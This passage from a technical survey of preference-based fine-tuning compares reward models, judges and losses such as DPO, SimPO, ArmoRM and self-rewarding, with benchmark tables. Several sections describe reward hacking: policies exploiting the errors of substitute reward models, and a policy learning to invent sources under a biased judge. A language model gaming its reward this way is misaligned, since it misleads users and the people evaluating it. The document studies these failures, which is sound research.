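| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.7% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 53.4% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.4% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
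| MBPP (code) | 62.3% | 60.3% | 60.8% |

Iterative DPO improved on the starting policy in every test except the two on code. The drop on HumanEval is one problem out of 164, and the drop on MBPP is 1.5 points. The mathematics score rose by 6.5 points. Snorkel's model lost about five, but the two runs also started from different models.

The chat scores depend partly on choices outside the loop. Another version of the policy scored 44.8% on AlpacaEval and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but its academic results fell significantly. Dong and colleagues released the lower-scoring model after people compared answers to a random set of prompts. That model's AlpacaEval score rose from 31.3% to 37.2% with a different configuration of the GPT-4 judge.

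Dong and colleagues also credit part of the gain to formatting. When asked what gremolata is, the policy trained on fixed answers wrote a paragraph, while the iteratively trained policy wrote a numbered list of ingredients, followed by preparation and serving advice.

### Changing the ranker and penalising length

Dong and colleagues repeated the run with UltraRM in place of their own reward model. They also tried their own model with a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character from an answer's score. An answer 500 characters longer than another must then score half a point higher to beat it. This penalty can change which answer wins, unlike the length term that Liu and colleagues added to the DPO loss.

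| Ranker | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mean length on Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New reward model (8B) | 31.3% | 29.1% | 656 | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| The same, with length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% | 382 | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 20.7% | 24.3% | 745 | 78.9% | 63.7% |

UltraRM is the larger ranker, but it trained the weaker policy, which did worse on AlpacaEval than a policy trained with DPO on fixed answers, so a larger ranker doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. UltraRM's scores also correlated more strongly with answer length, at 0.19 on average against 0.06 for the new reward model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the new model's extra data helped, since the preferred answers in three of the added datasets are shorter than the rejected ones. Training loss was lower with UltraRM's preferences, which suggests they were easier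 for the policy to learn, possibly because they followed a simple pattern such as favouring longer answers.

The length penalty raised the AlpacaEval score by 6.8 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0. The benchmarks rank the two policies in opposite order because Arena-Hard had no correction for length in this test.

### How ArmoRM combines 19 scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed ArmoRM to show why it prefers an answer, which a single score can't do. They took Dong and colleagues' reward model, froze its network and replaced the final layer with one that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, safety, code readability and verbosity.

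The ratings come from datasets in which a person or a language model graded each answer on a scale. ArmoRM learns to predict these grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Converting them into preference pairs would discard information, because a win by 5 to 1 would get the same label as a win by 3 to 2.

A second, much smaller network, called the gate, reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each rating. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A request that could lead to dangerous advice should put more weight on safety, and a mathematics question more on correctness. The final score is

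score = sum over i of gᵢ · (rᵢ − λᵢ · v),

where rᵢ is a rating, gᵢ is its weight and v is the verbosity rating. The gate learns its weights from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss.

The λ terms correct for verbosity, since most of the ratings rise with it. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness rating of 0.80 and a verbosity rating of 0.90, while a shorter one has 0.75 and 0.50. With λ = 0.3, their adjusted ratings are 0.53 and 0.60, so the shorter answer wins. Wang and colleagues set each λ so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback's answers. This doesn't guarantee zero correlation for answers a policy writes later.

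The gate takes only the prompt as input, so the policy cannot shift the weights by changing its answer. Developers can also inspect the weights. Sample code on the model's public page, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, picks out the three ratings with the largest weights for a given prompt.

### From PairRM to ArmoRM

The SimPO loss replaces DPO's comparison with a reference model by a simpler quantity, the average log-probability per token:

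loss = −log σ( β · [average for preferred answer − average for rejected answer] − γ ).

Averaging keeps an answer's length from inflating or shrinking its score, and γ is the target minimum gap between the two answers' scores. The loss has no reference model to keep the policy near its starting point.

To compare rankers, the team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the ranker picked the best and the worst. Training then made a single pass, so this is one round of the loop. The team ran nine losses with each ranker. Four appear below, including KTO, which learns from good and bad answers separately instead of in pairs. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

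| Loss | AlpacaEval, PairRM | AlpacaEval, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | GSM8K, PairRM | GSM8K, ArmoRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% | 58.2% | 56.3% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 26.4% | 27.3% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
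| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 50.7% | 55.7% |

Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM improved the chat results for all nine losses, by an average of 7.2 points on AlpacaEval but only 2.7 on Arena-Hard. With DPO, PairRM produced about 80% of the gain that ArmoRM did on Arena-Hard. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of ranker, since the nine policies trained with PairRM ranged from 26.9% to 44.7% on AlpacaEval.

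With SimPO, the average answer length fell from 1,825 to 1,777 characters, so longer answers do not explain the improvement. But the team also raised SimPO's β from 2.5 to 10 and its γ from 1.4 to 3 when it changed the ranker, so the 9-point gain may not come from ArmoRM alone.

### The cost in mathematics

Although ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 97.3% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the policies trained on its preferences still got worse at GSM8K. With DPO, the GSM8K score fell by 14 points, compared with 19 under PairRM.

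One explanation in *SimPO* is that these losses can widen the gap between two answers without making the better one more likely. Two answers to a math problem may differ by a single digit, so lowering the probability of one can easily lower the other's too.

The strength of training also matters. The team varied the learning rate while training Llama with SimPO, and measured mathematics and general knowledge without worked examples in the prompt:

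| Learning rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the highest rate preserved almost all of the mathematical ability but cut the AlpacaEval score to 44.6%, the score PairRM's labels had produced at the full rate. The better ranker's apparent advantage is therefore about as large as the effect of one training setting. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss had a similar effect, raising GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowering the AlpacaEval score to 41.4%.

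This trade-off did not appear with Google's Gemma-2-9B. Training it with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels raised its AlpacaEval score from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its GSM8K accuracy went from 87.4% to 88.0%.

### A better judge or a closer match to GPT-4?

ArmoRM is 20 times the size of PairRM and starts from a newer language model. It scores each answer separately and doesn't have PairRM's tight limit on answer length. People supplied about 65,000 (11%) of the roughly 585,000 training examples behind its 19 ratings, and language models, mostly GPT-4, supplied the rest. GPT-4 probably supplied about half of PairRM's training data.

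GPT-4 Turbo judges both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and on AlpacaEval it also writes the answers that the policy has to beat. The policy's win rate should rise if ArmoRM's labels are more often right, but also if they are no better and just closer to the ones GPT-4 would give, so the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. Accuracy on preference tests doesn't settle this either, because in *R-Align* (2026) it correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies.

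*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language-model judges favour models trained on data written by the judge itself, by a model that shares its ancestry, or by another model in the same family. Here the ranker only chooses between the policy's own answers and does not write the training data, so the bias could be weaker.

Scores on tests with answer keys don't depend on such taste, and they suggest that ArmoRM's labels really were somewhat better. Seven of the nine losses gave higher GSM8K accuracy with ArmoRM than with PairRM. The average score on six academic tests was higher for all nine, but only by 0.5 to 2.5 points, much less than the average gain of seven points on AlpacaEval.

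Another possible cause is that ArmoRM and the Llama policy both derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored well on the benchmark. Gemma's large gains show that ArmoRM can improve an unrelated policy, but without a PairRM run on Gemma, we can't tell how much the shared starting model helped Llama.

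Human votes are a more independent check. The SimPO team entered its Gemma model in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th in September 2024, compared with 36th for the original. People therefore preferred the trained model too, but the team entered no version trained with PairRM. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes the kind of experiment that could separate the two explanations. It had nine reward models each label a shared pool of 128,000 answers, used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels, and had Chatbot Arena's visitors compare the results. The cost of human evaluation limited the experiment to these nine models, all recent and high-scoring.

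### Changing only the judge

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether choosing informative answer pairs for an online version of DPO works better than choosing pairs at random, and found little benefit. They also changed the judge while holding the prompts, starting policies, sampling and training budget fixed, so the experiment shows how different judges affect the same small policies (1.7 to 3 billion parameters in the main tests).

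Their weakest judge used DeBERTa-v3-large, the network PairRM also starts from. Policies trained with it often beat their starting model in more than 90% of comparisons, but some lost over ten points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the judge, the Qwen3-1.7B policy won only 50% to 60% of comparisons, and the trade-off with benchmark accuracy was milder.

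These win rates cannot be used to rank the judges, because each judge also scored the policy trained on its feedback. The DeBERTa policies had simply learned to produce responses that DeBERTa scored highly.

On harmlessness prompts with randomly chosen pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points with the DeBERTa judge, but the standard deviation was 14.1 points because some runs collapsed and others barely changed. Beaver-7B, a much larger judge built for safety, produced an average loss of 9.6 points and an even wider spread. Choosing pairs by the policy's uncertainty prevented nearly all of the loss with both judges, although each update took about 20 times as long.

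## Judges weaker than the model they train

In the SPPO runs, the policies were about 20 times the size of the judge. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), the largest was about 100 times the judge's size. The judge, OPT-125M, is a language model with 125 million parameters, and it labelled comparisons for policies with up to 13 billion. These policies did about as well as ones trained on human labels, even though the judge agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

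### A labeller with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li took about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between chat replies, and split them into two parts. The procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune OPT-125M on the preferred answers in the first part, then train it with DPO on the human comparisons.
2. Hide the human labels in the second part and let OPT-125M choose the better answer in each pair.
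3. Fine-tune the larger policy on the chosen answers, then train it with DPO on OPT-125M's labels.

OPT-125M scores each answer instead of writing a verdict. The score is β log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)], where π and π₀ are the model's probabilities after and before DPO training. This is the model's implicit reward, a quantity from the derivation of DPO. If DPO doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B, OPT-125M labels A as the better answer, even if B is still more probable.

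For comparison, Tao and Li trained the same policies on the same pairs with the original human labels. They graded the results with a gold reward model, a larger model (7 billion parameters) that stands in for human preference.

| Source of the labels | Score of the OPT-1.3B policy | Score of the Mistral-7B policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
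| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning. Over five other random splits of the data, it averaged 4.81 after training with weak labels and 4.67 with human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 also rated the policies trained on weak and human labels about equal when comparing their answers to 100 prompts. A labeller trained on only a sixteenth of the comparisons, roughly 6,000, did nearly as well.

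Replacing OPT-125M with a 1.3-billion-parameter or 8-billion-parameter labeller made little difference, and labels from GPT-4 produced a slightly worse policy. But GPT-4 was guided only by a written prompt, while the other labellers were trained on the same crowdworkers' choices. The gold reward model was trained on a collection of preference data from LLM-Blender that probably includes those choices too, so its grades may favour the crowdworkers' standard over GPT-4's. In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, the gold model was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa judge, which is smaller than every policy it graded.

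### When the weak labels disagree with people

In one prompt, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowdworker preferred a reply that only asked what the user meant, while OPT-125M chose one that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The gold reward model agreed with OPT-125M here, as it did in 44.3% of the disagreements.

Most disagreements were over answers of similar quality:

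| Pairs | Share | Gold score of OPT-125M's choice | Gold score of the other answer | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT-125M agrees with people | 60.6% | 5.93 | 3.66 | +2.27 |
| OPT-125M disagrees with people | 39.4% | 5.17 | 5.53 | −0.36 |

Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to choose the better answer in each pair ten times. On average, it made its more frequent choice 84% of the time on pairs where OPT-125M agreed with people, and 66% of the time where OPT-125M disagreed with them. Choosing at random ten times would give an average of about 62%, so GPT-4 could barely distinguish the answers in the second group either.

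Agreement with people therefore understates how useful these labels are. Across all pairs, the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by 1.52 points under the human labels and by 1.23 under OPT-125M's, which keep about four-fifths of the difference in quality. Randomly reversing 39.4% of the human labels would give the same 60.6% agreement but leave a difference of only 0.32, because many of the reversals would fall on pairs with a clear winner. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on both kinds of labels:

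| Labels used | OPT-125M's labels | Human labels with random reversals |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only those that match the human choice | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only those that contradict it | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Training only on OPT-125M's contradictions of people still improved the policy, while training only on random reversals made it worse than the untuned model.

### Random and systematic errors

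A policy learns from thousands of comparisons, so no single label matters much. If a direct answer is always better than an evasive one, and a judge picks the direct answer 60% of the time with independent errors, the majority verdict over 101 such comparisons is right about 98% of the time. Over 1,001 comparisons, it is wrong less than once in a billion. Reaching the same confidence with this judge takes about 13 times as many labels as with one that is right 80% of the time. The score of 3.91 for randomly reversed labels suggests that real training averages less efficiently than a vote.

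More data doesn't correct a judge's systematic errors. Suppose a second judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs. In the other fifth, one answer cites an invented source, and the judge prefers that answer 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, much better than the first judge's. Yet over 101 comparisons involving invented sources, the majority of its verdicts would favour the answers that cite them about 98% of the time. A policy trained on this judge's labels would learn to make up sources, and extra labels would make it learn this more reliably.

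Tao and Li's experiment provides little evidence about this danger. OPT-125M labelled a fixed set of answers once, so the policy had no chance to find and repeat the kinds of answers that OPT-125M overrates. A policy can do this over several rounds of training, and simulations suggest that smaller reward models are easier to exploit.

### Annotator size with fresh answers

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, compared PaLM 2 judges of three sizes. The policy they trained was the extra-small (XS) version of Google's PaLM 2. At each step, the policy wrote two answers, the judge was prompted to pick the better one, and the policy took a DPO step on that choice. The table gives the policy's win rate on summarisation against four other models, with Gemini Pro picking the winner.

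| Opponent | XS annotator | S annotator | L annotator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised starting model | 82.3% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| DPO on fixed human comparisons | 35.8% | 46.7% | 82.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from AI labels | 41.3% | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from human labels | 50.4% | 63.9% | 87.5% |

Even the smallest annotator improved the policy, but annotator size mattered much more than it did for Tao and Li. The policy trained with the XS annotator usually lost to DPO in human comparisons, though human raters scored the two closer together, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. They gave the policy trained with the L annotator 3.95.

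The XS annotator also improved a policy larger than itself. On helpfulness prompts, PaLM 2-S trained with this annotator's feedback beat its supervised starting model 77.4% of the time and a model trained with DPO on human comparisons 59.4% of the time. With the L annotator, these figures rose to 92.2% and 89.3%.

Prompting may explain why size mattered here. Guo and colleagues' annotators saw no labelled examples from the task, so they had to rely on general ability, which grows with size. Tao and Li's labellers had already learned the task's standard from thousands of human choices. The two experiments also used different answers, models and referees, so we can't tell from comparing them whether prompting is the reason.

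Training a separate reward model can also produce a worse policy than using the judge directly. Guo and colleagues also ran on-policy DPO with a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with PaLM 2-L as the direct judge. They suspect that the fixed reward model became less reliable as the policy's answers changed.

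### The gap between writing and judging

Guo and colleagues argue that a weak model can teach a stronger one because choosing between two answers is easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues explain the success of on-policy DPO in the same way and call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap.

Judging a route through a maze is simpler than finding one, because a judge only has to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model usually starts from the same network as the policy, so it usually isn't smaller. But Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks of any size tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler rules. In their summarisation tests, with models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model much larger than the policy was no better at best-of-n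 selection than one of equal size, and a much smaller one was hardly any worse.

They also tested other explanations for on-policy DPO's lead over DPO on fixed answers. If the lead came from having more answers to train on, extra prompts should have widened it, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The lead stayed at 10 to 12 points when they trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons.

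If the gap is the real cause, the lead should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues constructed two:

- **Two-word summaries.** They cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5 and used GPT-4o's preferences. With so few possible answers, a model that can score them all can also find the best one. On-policy training added about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a hidden reference.** They ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference that a person wrote. A judge would have to know the reference for each post, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. On-policy training added nothing. A second pass over the fixed comparisons still raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

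Both results fit the prediction, but each change also affects something besides the gap. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to do better than another, and a reward model trained on ROUGE-L rankings may have been inaccurate.

### When the judge cannot recognise a correct answer

The ROUGE-L experiment is an extreme case of a common problem. A small judge may lack the knowledge to check whether a date is right, and checking a long proof can take nearly as much skill as writing it. PairRM, for example, did no better than chance on RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

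Suppose a policy writes five solutions to a problem, one of them correct, and the judge's ranking is unrelated to correctness. The correct solution then has a one in five chance of becoming the preferred answer and the same chance of becoming the rejected one. The other three-fifths of the time, both answers in the pair are wrong. On average, training doesn't move the policy towards correct solutions, however many pairs it uses. If the judge ranks answers with a confident tone or a tidy layout higher, the policy will learn that style instead. Where an answer key exists, using it to rank the solutions avoids this problem.

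Guo and colleagues note that good answers are harder to tell apart than poor ones, so a weak judge could gradually become less useful as the policy improves.

### The policy as its own judge

The policy can also judge its own answers, which removes the need for a second model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, keeping only grades that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five three times. They used DPO to train it on the answers with the highest and lowest average grades.

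| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Mean length | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round of self-judging | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples, which a fixed reward model can't do. But its answers more than doubled in length, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. Yuan and colleagues also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round. They expect the improvement to level off in practice.

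Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replaced the written grades with the implicit reward that Tao and Li's labeller used. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and uses its implicit reward to rank 16 of its own answers to each prompt. After two rounds, it had raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 much further than written self-grading had:

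| Starting model | Before | Written self-grading | DICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 12.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO | 18.2% | 21.8% | 27.6% |

DICE depends heavily on a length penalty. Without one, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. After a first round of training on Zephyr's own answers alone, the win rate was 13.3% without the penalty and 18.9% with it. In the full method, half of the training pairs came from UltraFeedback, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned there. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

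### What an outside judge adds

The objective from the first section shows why self-judging might stop improving the model. Its ideal policy multiplies the current probability of each answer by e^(r/β). DICE's implicit reward is β log(π₁/π₀), where π₀ and π₁ are the model before and after its original DPO training. If β stays the same, the ideal next policy is therefore proportional to π₁ · (π₁/π₀). An answer that became twice as likely in the original training becomes twice as likely again, before rescaling. Training pushes the model further in the direction of the original comparisons but adds no new information about what people want.

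*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which the reward is the log-probability that the policy gives its own answer. Suppose a policy gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 1, the ideal next policy squares these and rescales them, which gives 66%, 24% and 11%. This shifts probability toward the answer that was already most likely, which helps if that answer is usually right. The paper cites experiments from 2025 in which this reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. If the 50% answer is wrong, self-judging makes the mistake more likely, whereas an outside judge might score the 30% answer higher.

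The outside judge has this advantage only if its errors differ from the policy's, and a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons may share many of them. Researchers also disagree about whether a separate reward model or the policy's implicit reward ranks the policy's answers better. In Swamy and colleagues' best-of-n tests, a separate reward model clearly beat DPO's implicit reward. In Chen and colleagues' test, the implicit reward did better, agreeing with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. But those 500 pairs came from DICE's training set, which consists of the answers that the implicit reward scored furthest apart after the length penalty, and this probably favoured the implicit reward.

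Later work has tried to make self-judging more reliable. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the different judges within one model agree, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses past and future versions of the model to keep preferred and rejected answers distinct.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reintroduces an outside judge. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research and grades them, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives written feedback to improve the grading. Training on Haiku's unaided grades is the baseline, and training directly on Opus's scores is the upper limit. The method aims to close as much of the gap between the two as possible with few calls to Opus.

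## Why the most accurate reward model may not be the best teacher

The reward model that ranks the most answer pairs correctly may not train the best policy, although developers who take one off the shelf usually look for high accuracy. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average result on nine tests from 54.1 to only 54.5, while one that scored 55.6 on the benchmark raised it to 60.7.

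*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for such mismatches. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses how far apart they are.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B, and the policy writes each half the time. A "wide" and a "narrow" reward model both rank A first, so both are perfectly accurate:

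| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Reward variance | Pull towards A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrow | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Reward variance for a prompt is the average squared difference between the score of each answer the policy generates and the policy's mean score. Answers that the policy rarely generates hardly affect this variance, so the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another.

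The last column shows why the distances matter. Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that includes PPO, change the policy in the direction that raises its average score fastest. If p is the probability of A, raising the log-odds of A increases the average score at the rate

p(1 − p) · (score of A − score of B).

This is 0.5 for the wide model and 0.005 for the narrow one. Under the narrow model, a policy that always writes A scores only 0.02 more than one that always writes B, so the gradient for training is close to zero.

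Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 100 would make the two models identical, so Razin and colleagues put all scores on a common scale before comparing variances. But a single multiplier can't fix a model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others. It also can't help much if the large gaps involve only answers that the policy almost never writes. Training estimates the slope from a few sampled answers, and a larger multiplier also amplifies the noise in that estimate. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern.

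### How low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove a minimum for the time t that a policy needs to improve by a given amount:

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3).

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network is to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to improvements in both the learned score and the true reward. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

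The proof shows that when variance is low, the slope also changes slowly, so it cannot make up for a weak start by steepening as soon as the policy moves.

Training can take much longer than the lower bound. The variances in the two-answer example differ by a factor of 10,000, which raises the bound by a factor of about 22, but without a KL penalty the narrow model would take 100 times as long because every step is 100 times smaller. *MMR1* (2025), which concerns models that reason about images as well as text, proves a result in the other direction for a basic policy-gradient method. The expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance.

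Another theorem by Razin and colleagues compares a perfectly accurate reward model with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, so improvement can take arbitrarily long. The inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than the rest and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With 100 possible answers there are 4,950 pairs, and it can correctly rank only the 99 that include the good answer, so its accuracy is at most 2%. The policy still learns to write the good answer, and how long this takes depends on how often it wrote that answer at first.

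These are extreme cases, and the theorem does not show that inaccuracy helps. A more general version shows that reward models at almost any level of accuracy can train a policy quickly or slowly. The proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a policy that can adjust each answer's probability independently. The bound on training time doesn't need the last assumption, so it covers ordinary language models.

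The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Suppose X and Y are both good answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to X while another gives a high score only to Y. A policy that writes X fairly often but almost never writes Y learns quickly from the first model. It learns very little from the second, which gives nearly all its answers the same low score. For a policy that often writes Y and rarely X, the second model is the better teacher.

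### Testing the theory with a simulated true reward

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward model, an inexpensive substitute for measuring true quality directly. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM-labelled answer pairs for about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The five differed only in how many prompts had answer pairs written by the policy instead of UltraFeedback's original answers.

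They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. This preserves every ranking but leaves almost no signal on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
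| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, partly shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy on about 8,300 other prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with those of other samples for the same prompt. The partly shrunk ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned substitute worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, which had lower variance than all five substitutes.

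This advantage was temporary. True quality levelled off sooner with the substitutes and sometimes fell as the policy began to exploit their errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also moved less from the starting policy to reach a given level of quality.

Razin and colleagues measured how well each property of the six reward models predicted the rise in true reward after the first of six epochs. They also repeated the experiment with smaller policies. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

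| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' prompts | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted the learned score better than it predicted true quality. In the main experiment, its correlation with the rise in the learned score was 0.98. The combined measure was the best predictor of true quality in every row, though only barely in the last row, where the five trained reward models had similar variances.

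The case for variance over accuracy relies heavily on the partly shrunk ArmoRM. In the main experiment, the five ordinary reward models have the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so they can't show which property matters. Measuring after one epoch also favours reward models that produce fast early gains. The experiment shows that a policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks answers perfectly, but it is weaker evidence about how often this happens with the reward models developers use.

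Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback's answers is the closest to an off-the-shelf ranker. It was the most accurate on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking. Training on the policy's own answers for a quarter of the prompts raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 2.9 points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's by only 0.8.

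### The same reward models with different policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion. The table shows the rise in each policy's ArmoRM score on a normalised scale, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets. "SFT" marks policies they fine-tuned on example answers, and "Instruct" marks Meta's chat versions.

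| Policy | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

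The largest reward model was the best teacher for only one policy. GRM-Llama, which has the highest RewardBench score, was best for four of the six policies, so the benchmark was of some help in choosing a teacher. But some of these leads are small. The differences for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are within the variation between repeated runs, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost its lead with Llama-3.2-1B SFT when a similar algorithm, GRPO, replaced RLOO.

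High variance alone does not make a reward model the best teacher. RM-Gemma had the highest variance with all six policies, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' answer pairs correctly and was never the best teacher. With Pythia-1B, the score it gave rose by 0.474, while the true reward rose by 0.108.

### Benchmark scores, best-of-n and PPO

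Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close its scores are, because the answer it scores highest also has the highest true reward.

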